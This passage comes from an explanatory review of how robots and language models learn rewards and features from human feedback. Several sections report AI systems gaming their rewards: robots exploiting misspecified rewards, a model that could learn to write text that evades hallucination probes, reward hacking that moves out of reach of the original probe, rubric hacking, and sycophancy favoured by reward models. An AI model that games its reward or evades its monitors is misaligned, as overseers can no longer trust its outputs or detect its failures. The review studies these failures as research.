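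SIRL therefore shows a person three paths and asks which two are most alike. Two paths that both stay low and avoid the laptop should count as alike even if they look different on screen. A network φ turns each path into six numbers, and the distance between two paths is

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

If the person says that ξ₁ and ξ₂ are alike and ξ₃ is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₁, ξ₃) + α, 0) + max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₂, ξ₃) + α, 0)

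The loss reaches zero when the squared distance between the two similar paths is smaller than the squared distance from each of them to the odd one out by at least the margin α. Suppose φ outputs only one number, α is 1, and the three paths are at 0, 1 and 2. The first term is max(1 − 4 + 1, 0) = 0, but the second is max(1 − 1 + 1, 0) = 1, because ξ₂ is halfway between the other two. Moving ξ₂ to 0.75 reduces the loss to zero. The loss depends only on distances, so rotating the whole space doesn't change it, and none of the six numbers has to match a feature a person would recognise.

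The researchers first tested this with simulated people who judged similarity by four true features. For a robot arm whose paths each consisted of 2,037 numbers, 1,000 answers gave better features and more accurate rewards than any of the alternatives. With only 100 answers, the rewards were no more accurate than those from an untrained, random network. The random network often beat networks trained on ordinary preference comparisons. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those networks had learned features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data.

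Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm. Features trained on all 1,000 answers predicted height above the table and distance from the laptop about twice as well as a random network did (p < 0.0001). They also improved the rewards learned from people's own comparisons (p = 0.025). The features still helped a person when they were trained only on the other nine people's similarity answers (p = 0.043), so a new user can benefit from answers that others have already given.

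The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some people judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle. Others struggled when paths differed in both height and distance from the laptop, because they had to decide which difference mattered more. Their answers may have reflected their preferences as well as their features. The researchers had also told participants which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can reveal a feature nobody has thought of.

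### Ranking videos to train the features

A robot with a camera has an even larger feature problem, because each image contains thousands of details that might matter. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, start from a network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs. They retrain only its last layer, which turns each video frame into 32 numbers. Their method, RAPL, uses preferences to define similarity, which SIRL tries to avoid. If a person ranks video i above j, and j above k, RAPL assumes that j is more like i than k is:

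P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with closeness in place of reward. Training maximises the sum of these probabilities over all the rankings. To calculate d, RAPL uses optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video with those of another to minimise the total difference between matched frames, measured on their 32 numbers.

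The rankings train only the features. The reward comes from comparing the robot's behaviour with a video of good behaviour:

r(t) = −Σ μ(t, t′) c(t, t′)

The sum runs over the frames t′ of the good video. c(t, t′) measures how much the robot's frame t differs from t′, and μ(t, t′) is how strongly the two are paired in the matching that minimizes the total difference. The robot scores well if its frames resemble those in the good video, as measured by the learned features.

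In simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 simulated rankings, the arm trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly the same as when trained on the true reward. A standard reward model trained on the same rankings led to only about 10% success, but it didn't have the ten good videos that RAPL used. Image features never trained on preferences are a fairer comparison, because they were used with the same videos and reward formula. They also led to only about 10% success, so the retrained features seem to explain the gain. With just 25 rankings, RAPL still reached about 45%.

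In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) later tested RAPL on a real robot arm with 20 human rankings per task. They used the learned reward to rank 200 more examples, then retrained the arm on these. The table shows the share of 15 tests in which the user judged the arm's behaviour good.

| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
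|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pick up a bag of crisps by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two tests, so RAPL did about as well on the cup and the crisps as a method trained on five times as many human rankings, but it did worse on the fork. Needing fewer rankings matters in robotics, where collecting 200 for one task took the team about a day.

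RAPL's features may be less reusable than SIRL's. If two videos are equally bad, one because the arm crushes the crisps and the other because it drops them, training on the rankings does little to make RAPL's features distinguish them. A user whose priorities later change might have to rank videos again.

### Learning features from many people

Reward models for language models usually combine everyone's comparisons into one reward. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, always choosing the first disappoints nearly half of them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead give every person the same features but different weights. Person h's reward for response y to request x is

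r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

A language model with a new final layer computes the features φ. During training, the data must record which rater made each comparison, though not the rater's identity. Training then adjusts the shared features and each rater's weights together to minimise

−log σ(w_h · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)))

for every comparison in which rater h preferred y to y′. For a newcomer, the features stay fixed and only the new person's weights need fitting. This is ordinary logistic regression, which works with little data.

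#### Two features and two people

Suppose the model has learned two features. Response A scores (1.0, 0.2) on them and response B scores (0.4, 1.0), so the difference is (0.6, −0.8). Ana's weights are (3, 1) and Ben's are (1, 3).

| Person | Difference in reward, A − B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Ben | 1 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.8 | 14% |

A reward model that treats the two people as one would predict a 44% chance that each prefers A, and a system trained on it would choose B for both. The first feature might rise when a response gives examples and the second when it gives warnings, but the calculation doesn't require anyone to know this.

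Suppose a newcomer also picks A over B, which suggests that 0.6w₁ is greater than 0.8w₂. The newcomer then prefers a response that is 0.5 higher on both features, which suggests that w₁ + w₂ is positive. Both inequalities can hold only if w₁ is positive, but w₂ could still be positive or negative. Because people make mistakes, a real newcomer would need to make more choices.

#### How many comparisons, and from whom?

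Barreto and colleagues found that about 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the model well to a new person, and that additional comparisons helped only slightly. With ten comparisons, the model predicted about 70% of that person's choices. Refitting only the last layer of a standard reward model was no better than leaving it unadapted. The standard model was trained without regard to who made each choice, so its features probably missed much of what people disagreed about. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompt.

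However, the people were simulated. Each one liked or disliked 13 properties that a program could measure, such as a response's length or number of adverbs, and always chose the response with the higher total, so preferences were a weighted sum by design, as in the test of CB-RM. In a second test, existing reward models supplied the preferences. The method matched or beat the standard model in most cases after 50 comparisons, but each of these reward models represents the average of a group. Individual people may be less consistent, or have preferences that don't fit a weighted sum.

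The researchers also worked out how to divide a budget of comparisons between raters. With m raters who each make n comparisons, their limit on the gap between the model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population is, for large m, roughly

√(2g(a/n + b)/m)

The term a measures how much the error varies between one person's comparisons, b measures how much the average error varies between people, and g depends on how certain we want to be. More comparisons per person reduce a/n but leave b unchanged, so even unlimited data from ten people can't represent everyone. If a and b are equal, spreading 1,000 comparisons over 1,000 people instead of ten makes this limit about seven times smaller. In practice, each person has to make more than one comparison, or the model can't estimate their weights.

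### Rewards from a model's own activations

All these methods train new features on human feedback. A large language model already has many features, and they may represent whether a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) presents Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), which uses such information to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as facts.

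RLFR reads the model's activations with four probes, which are small trained classifiers. People have named what each probe should detect, such as a successful correction, but nobody has named the features in the activations that the probe uses. Training works like this:

1. The model writes a long, factual answer. One probe marks each checkable claim, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
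2. If this probability is at least 70%, the model has to reconsider the claim in a separate prompt. It can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. A good correction can earn up to 0.95 and a good retraction up to about 0.65, so the model has a reason to supply the right answer if it can. Vague responses earn nothing, and unreadable ones lose 0.2.
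4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn higher scores.

During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, so only the text can change the score. If they read the model being trained, it could raise its score by changing its activations without improving the text.

The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model with web search, rather than from human raters. It checked about five million claims and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand.

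#### What makes up the 58%

RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58% on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. For this result, the model wrote 32 versions of each correction or retraction, and the probes helped choose one. The next table shows where the reduction came from, with counts averaged over three runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
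| Trained model, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After allowing for the claims these resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest part comes from the model seeing its own corrections, which seems to make it more careful in the rest of the answer. The model also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64. The last row subtracts false claims the model retracted or corrected and adds true claims it wrongly changed. Readers would still see the retracted claims in the final answer, followed by the retraction.

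Much of this reduction doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The original model already achieved a reduction of about 31% when the same probes interrupted it. Training it to imitate good corrections and retractions raised this to 39%. Without interruptions, the model trained with RLFR makes only 10% fewer false claims, so the full benefit depends on continuing to run the probes.

The probes seem to extract information that the model can't easily express in words. Choosing the best of 256 corrections by Gemma's own ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, helped only slightly. Choosing with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the detected hallucinations.

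The probes were also about 90 times cheaper than asking Gemini to grade every attempt, costing $3,818 over the first 300 training steps compared with an estimated $344,064. This excludes the labels used to train the two scoring probes. At the same price per search, the labels would cost about $23,000, which reduces the saving to about 13-fold for a single run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

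#### Did the model game the reward?

Without interruptions, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6, so it wasn't using the most obvious trick of making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest drop was two points. Selecting responses by the trained model's activations worked as well as using the original's, so training hadn't made the probes unreliable.

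The detailed results do show that training made the model more likely to abandon true claims. The probes wrongly flag about one true claim per answer. The original model stood by these claims 29% to 43% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. RLFR rewarded corrections and retractions but not maintaining a claim, so the model learned to correct or retract whatever was flagged. In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken correction also disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about a court case, the model retracted a statement by saying it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it said.

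Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the evaluation can't reveal mistakes that Gemini makes consistently. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that with longer training the model might learn to write text that evades the probes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simple probes, which average the activations or use only the last one, were easy to evade as responses grew longer. RLFR's probes instead use attention, which lets them give more weight to the relevant words.

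In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, another Goodfire team (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to probes when developers train against them. They compared rewards from a frozen copy with rewards from probes updated during training. The frozen copy led to less harmful output at equal usefulness, and it left the trained model easier to monitor. In a separate test on reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task properly, they let training adjust the model's activations directly to lower the probe's score. The model hacked less, but the original probe became much worse at detecting the hacking that remained. A newly trained probe could detect it again, so the information was still in the activations but in a different form. A developer who kept using the old probe could therefore mistake a low score for good behaviour.

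## How learned or missing features lead to the wrong objective

Comparisons alone, even in unlimited number, can't ensure that a learner's unnamed features match the ones people use, because many different sets of features predict exactly the same choices. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability. The true reward or features are identifiable if unlimited feedback of the available kind could single them out.

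### Different features, identical choices

Take a reward w · φ, where φ is a list of feature values and w is a list of weights. Let A be any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo its effect. Now replace the features with φ′ = Aφ and the weights with w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is A⁻¹ with its rows and columns swapped. The new reward is

w′ · φ′ = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = wᵀφ = w · φ

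Each option has the same reward under both sets of features, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each choice the same probability under both. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets.

Different features and weights can produce the same reward, which does no harm until someone reads, edits or reuses the features. Suppose one robot scores paths on clearance from the laptop (c) and steadiness (s), with weights of 2 and 1. A second robot's features are "clearance plus steadiness" (c + s) and steadiness, with weights of 2 and −1. Both robots give every path the same score, because 2(c + s) − s = 2c + s. But someone who reads the second robot's weights would conclude that its owner dislikes steadiness. If an engineer deletes the steadiness feature from both robots, the first robot's reward becomes 2c and the second's becomes 2c + 2s.

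*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) makes the same point about concepts in general. Because nobody observes a model's underlying space directly, an algorithm can recover the concepts in that space only up to an invertible linear map.

Data from many people doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a model where everyone shares the same features but has different weights, applying an invertible matrix A to the features and A⁻ᵀ to each person's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that a learner can identify the total of several objectives from sufficiently varied comparisons, but that with three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations and reflections of the separate objectives fit equally well.

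### What can single out the right features

Concept labels can rule out mixtures such as "clearance plus steadiness", because a mixture won't match labels for clearance alone. This assumes that the labels are correct and cover everything that matters. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with probes trained on labels, on concepts that tended to occur together. The probes recovered the concepts significantly better than the autoencoders did at correlations up to 0.9.

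Sparsity works if two options usually differ in only a few concepts. Suppose some pairs of paths differ only by 1 in clearance and others only by 1 in steadiness. The first robot records these differences as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second as (1, 0) and (1, 1). An algorithm that prefers more zeros will choose the first robot's features. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves that under certain assumptions, sparsity leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined. One assumption is that the concepts change in sufficiently diverse combinations. If clearance and steadiness always rose together, the sparsest description would use a single feature for both.

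Using language narrows the choice to features that someone can describe. This approach assumes that people's real reasons have names, and that the person or language model scoring the options understands each name as intended.

An intervention changes one feature and holds the others fixed, for example by moving only the laptop. The change must affect nothing else the person cares about, which is hard to ensure with written responses.

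### Features that always move together

Suppose that in the training data, longer responses are always more thorough, and that both features have the same value, so φ₁ = φ₂. The reward is then

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ = (w₁ + w₂)φ₁

Only the sum of the weights affects the predictions, so only the sum can be learned. If people care about thoroughness with a weight of 2 and don't care about length, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so if it starts from zero, it ends at (1, 1).

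Thoroughness and length stop increasing together when a language model learns to pad its responses. Response A scores 1 on thoroughness and 0 on length, and response B scores 0 on thoroughness and 3 on length.

| Weights (thoroughness, length) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Predicted chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Learned: (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Also possible: (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 0.2% |
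| Also possible: (5, −3) | 5 | −9 | Over 99.9% |

The outcome can even depend on the units. If length were recorded in numbers twice as large, gradient descent would end with weights of 0.4 on thoroughness and 0.8 on length, and length would account for 80% of the reward in the training data.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so enough data could in principle separate them, but it may take a lot. In ordinary linear regression with two features, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. Compared with uncorrelated features, the variance is 1.6 times as large at ρ = 0.6, 5.3 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99.

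Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how correlated features in training data affect reward models. They calculated preferences between UltraFeedback responses from a score weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. The reward models received only the text. The table shows how often the models predicted the right choice in new examples.

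| Correlation in training | Same correlation in the test | Negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem, because the middle column falls by less than two points. The last column falls by almost seven points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what developers get in practice.

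### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

A small error in a reward can become a large one when a robot searches for behaviour that scores well. Tien, He and colleagues tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) on simulated tasks, including touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated 52,326 comparisons from each task's true reward, trained a neural network on them, then trained a robot to maximise the network's reward.

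| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the robot trained on the true reward, even though the second robot was more successful. The poor performance therefore came from the learned reward itself rather than from a failure to maximise it.

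In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a decrease in the signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance becomes negative behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. In Reacher, high reward was slightly correlated with fast rotation in the training data, so the arm folded up and spun.

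#### Distractor features

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving. The network also received distractors, such as joint angles and rotation speeds. Performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed them. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the signed distance is a relevant feature that the network had used incorrectly.

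#### Noisy preferences

The researchers tried four kinds of imperfect teacher. One chose according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, one gave slightly less weight to earlier events, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Accuracy on test comparisons stayed high, but the robots did much worse. The Boltzmann teacher mislabelled less than 3% of the comparisons, and collecting more comparisons from it seemed to make the results worse.

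#### Partial observation

In a separate set of feeding runs, the researchers removed all information about the food from the reward network's input. The robot succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the input included everything relevant. It brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food. Yet a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. A feature can thus be essential for learning what someone wants even if a robot can do the task without it.

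The itch-scratching task was hard to learn even with more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and no distractors. A successful scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force, and the network never learned this combination. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a "scratched" feature, which recorded whether a scratch had occurred. This is good evidence for supplying high-level features that people can name, although here the researchers already knew which one was missing.

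Two obvious remedies failed. Penalising behaviour unlike the training data made the results worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. Fifty rounds of new comparisons, which included the robot's latest behaviour, didn't solve the problem. All the preferences came from formulas, so the experiments don't show how often the same thing happens when people state the preferences.

### A repair for recorded data

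Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the case where a learner can ask only about existing recordings of behaviour. Their method, IMPEC, builds a single ranking of recordings. It picks the recording whose rank should reveal the most about the reward, then asks a person to compare it with recordings already in the ranking until it finds where the new one belongs. Each placement also implies a comparison with every other recording in the ranking. If the answers are reliable, ranking 100 recordings takes fewer than 600 questions and gives up to 4,950 comparisons.

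IMPEC was tested on six grid-world tasks designed to include coincidences. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to its goal and stops, the water becomes still when the agent succeeds, so a learner may reward standing still anywhere.

IMPEC raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1 in the simplest task and from 8.7 to 17.7 in one with lava to avoid, mainly because it picked the wrong goal less often. It made little difference in two other tasks. Chen and colleagues used only five runs per task, found p-values of up to 0.1, and call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". They also kept the noise in the answers low. No ranking would help if the recordings never showed still water away from the goal.

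### Length, formatting and sycophancy

Reward models for text have the same problem, because good responses often share superficial qualities. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five of these qualities: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each quality, a language model rewrote 100 responses to exaggerate it, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions had the side effects of rewriting. Three people, four reward models and three language models acting as judges compared each pair.

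The models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs.

A model's strong preference may match people's. The models chose lists over prose 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The reward models favoured sycophantic responses about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, but the language models acting as judges chose them 75–85% of the time.

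The training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. Annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time in the equivalent case. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. This suggests the models used these features as shortcuts for quality, much as the learner in the example used length.

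Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the exaggerated response was labelled as worse. Disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall benchmark scores stayed about the same. However, training a model to reject every exaggerated list could overcorrect where people do like lists.

Other papers address sycophancy and style separately. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted flattering phrases in part of a dataset. Of the reward models tested, a standard Bradley–Terry model trained on this dataset was generally the least accurate on natural examples, particularly when many of the phrases were present. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy increase after preference training, but that it is often unclear whether the reward model or the optimisation causes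 this. It proposes a constraint that stops agreement with the user from increasing during training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five stylistic features, including length and the number of paragraphs, when the reward model scores a response.

### Causes instead of correlations

Most of these repairs need someone to name the spurious feature first. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask under what conditions a reward model could learn the causes of people's choices from ordinary comparisons. Their main conditions are:

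- The learner's features include everything that affects the choice.
- Every combination of those features can occur in the data.
- Nothing hidden influences both which responses a person sees and which they prefer.

Chatbot data easily breaks the last condition, because people often write the requests themselves. For instance, medical experts ask specialised questions and also like detailed answers. A reward model may then learn that specialised questions should get detailed answers, even though the preference for detail comes from the experts who ask them.

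To test this, the researchers used the HH-RLHF dataset, with some artificial labels, to simulate one group of raters who cared about helpfulness and another who cared about harmlessness. When each group judged only its own kind of request, every reward model scored just under 55% on the other kind, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers then added a second network, trained to predict a rater's objective from the learned features. They trained the features to predict people's choices while making the second network less accurate, which discourages features that merely identify the type of request. This improved accuracy in predicting choices when the two groups' requests overlapped at least a little, but no design did well without any overlap. To use this method, developers must also know each rater's objective, and they usually don't.

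Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changing the model helps only to a limited extent. They recommend varying features deliberately when collecting data and asking people for their reasons. Reasons would help identify hidden objectives, but only as far as people know their own.

### Fixing one bias can create another

If several spurious features correlate with quality, removing one leaves the others available. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word).

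| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels after training, so the penalty caused the decline. One likely reason is that hedging makes responses longer, and reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that sound confident. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with others.

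Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can certify that a repair worked. Even a benchmark that includes the true reward can give identical results for a successful repair, one that moves the bias to another feature, and one that overcorrects. The difference appears only in what a language model writes after training on the repaired reward, which depends partly on the model the developer starts from. The researchers therefore recommend using the repaired reward to train a model or select responses, then measuring the responses' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their quality. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough to rule out that the bias had moved to another feature.

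In a retest on five reward models, one published length correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But among responses to the same request, the four newest models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original.

A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the request and the model. However, sycophancy didn't increase significantly in the training experiment.

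### When the reward leaves something out

The effects of a missing feature also get worse with optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a world with L attributes that a person cares about and a robot whose reward depends on only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can't increase them all indefinitely.
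- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's reward is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
- The robot keeps improving the world by that reward until it can do no better.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute it is rewarded for.

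Suppose two attributes share 10 units of a resource, so s₁ + s₂ = 10, and the person's utility is √s₁ + √s₂. The best division is 5 and 5, which gives a utility of 2√5 = 4.47. A robot that is rewarded only for s₁ moves everything there, and utility ends at √10 = 3.16. If it starts with s₁ = 2, this happens along the way:

| s₁ (the robot's reward) | s₂ | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
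| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The incomplete reward improves things at first, so it would seem to work in a short trial. The loss is limited here because s₂ can't fall below zero.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss is unlimited. First, for any level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it must be bounded, which roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both hold, fully optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any level we choose. Diminishing returns are one common way to meet the first condition.

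For example, suppose utility is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), there are the same 10 units to divide, and s₁ and s₂ can be negative. The best division is still 5 and 5, with a utility of about −0.01. If s₂ can fall to −5, the robot ends with s₁ = 15 and a utility of about −148. If s₂ can fall to −10, utility is about −22,000.

The theorems assume that the attributes compete with each other. If a reward omits accuracy but accurate responses tend to be clearer, rewarding clarity may improve both for a while. They also describe a robot that optimises as far as it can, so they don't predict when the harm begins.

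A reward function can also go wrong by rewarding something that is only useful as a step towards the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which even a small reward of this kind makes it optimal to stay at the intermediate step forever and never reach the goal.

#### The remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the robot keep the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in its reward is a real gain for the human. If the robot starts with s₁ = 2, s₂ = 5 and 3 unused units, it raises s₁ to 5 and reaches the best outcome. If it starts with s₁ = 2, s₂ = 8 and no unused units, it can't raise s₁, even though shifting three units from s₂ to s₁ would help. The harder problem is telling a robot not to change attributes that nobody has listed.

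The second remedy is to update the reward regularly. At each check, the person rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. When s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 8, these rates are 0.35 for s₁ and 0.18 for s₂, so the person rewards s₁. When both attributes are 5, the rates are equal, so the person switches the robot off. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to the checks. If s₁ has already reached 9 by the next check, utility has fallen to 4.00.

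Combining the two guarantees the best outcome if returns are diminishing. At each check, the person rewards the attributes that add the most and the least per unit of resource, and the robot holds the rest constant. But the person still has to know how much every attribute matters, including those left out of the reward, and someone who hasn't realised that they care about the laptop can't know this.

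### Do named features resist over-optimisation?

Language models show the same pattern of improvement followed by harm. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues in which optimising a learned reward beyond a certain point lowered the score given by a more trusted "gold" reward model.

Named features might reduce this problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that a single overall score makes it easy to earn reward through superficial qualities, and that separate criteria leave fewer loopholes. The argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a controlled test.

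Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards built from named criteria also have serious loopholes. They trained language models on medical and science questions, using another language model to judge each answer against a rubric written for that question. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

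With a weak judge, the share of these that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Typically, the weak judge had accepted a response that met only part of a requirement or was roughly on topic. With a stronger judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

A better judge didn't solve the second problem, that the criteria were incomplete. When the three models compared medical responses using the criteria, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions, but when they judged overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

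About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding something bad. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. This resembles the theorem, with conciseness as the attribute sacrificed to increase the others. However, the evidence is correlational, each setting had only one training run, and the judges were language models.

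Some researchers are trying to make criteria harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training begins, and it describes another method that randomly drops some criteria at every step. Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning sign that needs no outside judges. It measures how closely the model's ordinary responses resemble those it writes when it can see the criteria. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the score from the three stronger models, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

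Nobody has yet made a good comparison of over-optimisation in reward models with and without named features. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with a strong one, but both judges used named criteria. The main results for ArmoRM, CB-RM and SARM are accuracies on fixed sets of comparisons, which don't measure what happens when a language model is trained against these reward models. A fair test would train both kinds of reward model on the same human preferences, optimise language models equally hard against each, and have people judge the responses without knowing which reward model was used.

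Named criteria made the failure in the medical experiment easier to diagnose. Every part of the reward belonged to a written criterion, so the researchers could tell that the gains came from adding content. But they discovered the loss of accuracy and conciseness only by asking judges to ignore the criteria.

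## How closely a learner's features must match a person's

A robot could keep coffee away from a laptop without describing the scene the way its owner does. It only needs a reward that ranks the available paths as the owner would. That may not be enough if the situation later changes a lot, or if someone has to check the reward.

### Measuring the match

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues list four things that a good set of features should do. It should capture everything that matters for the task, leave out what doesn't, take little human effort to learn, and make sense to people. They turn the first three into a score for representation alignment:

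ψ = −min Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λd

φ_R is the robot's list of feature values in a situation and φ_H is the person's. The matrix F translates one list into the other using weighted sums, the minimum picks the best such translation, and the sum runs over all situations. F has to be this simple because a complicated translation would take many examples to learn. The robot has d features, and λ is the penalty for each.

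Suppose a person cares about clearance and steadiness, which take the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in three situations, and λ is 0.1.
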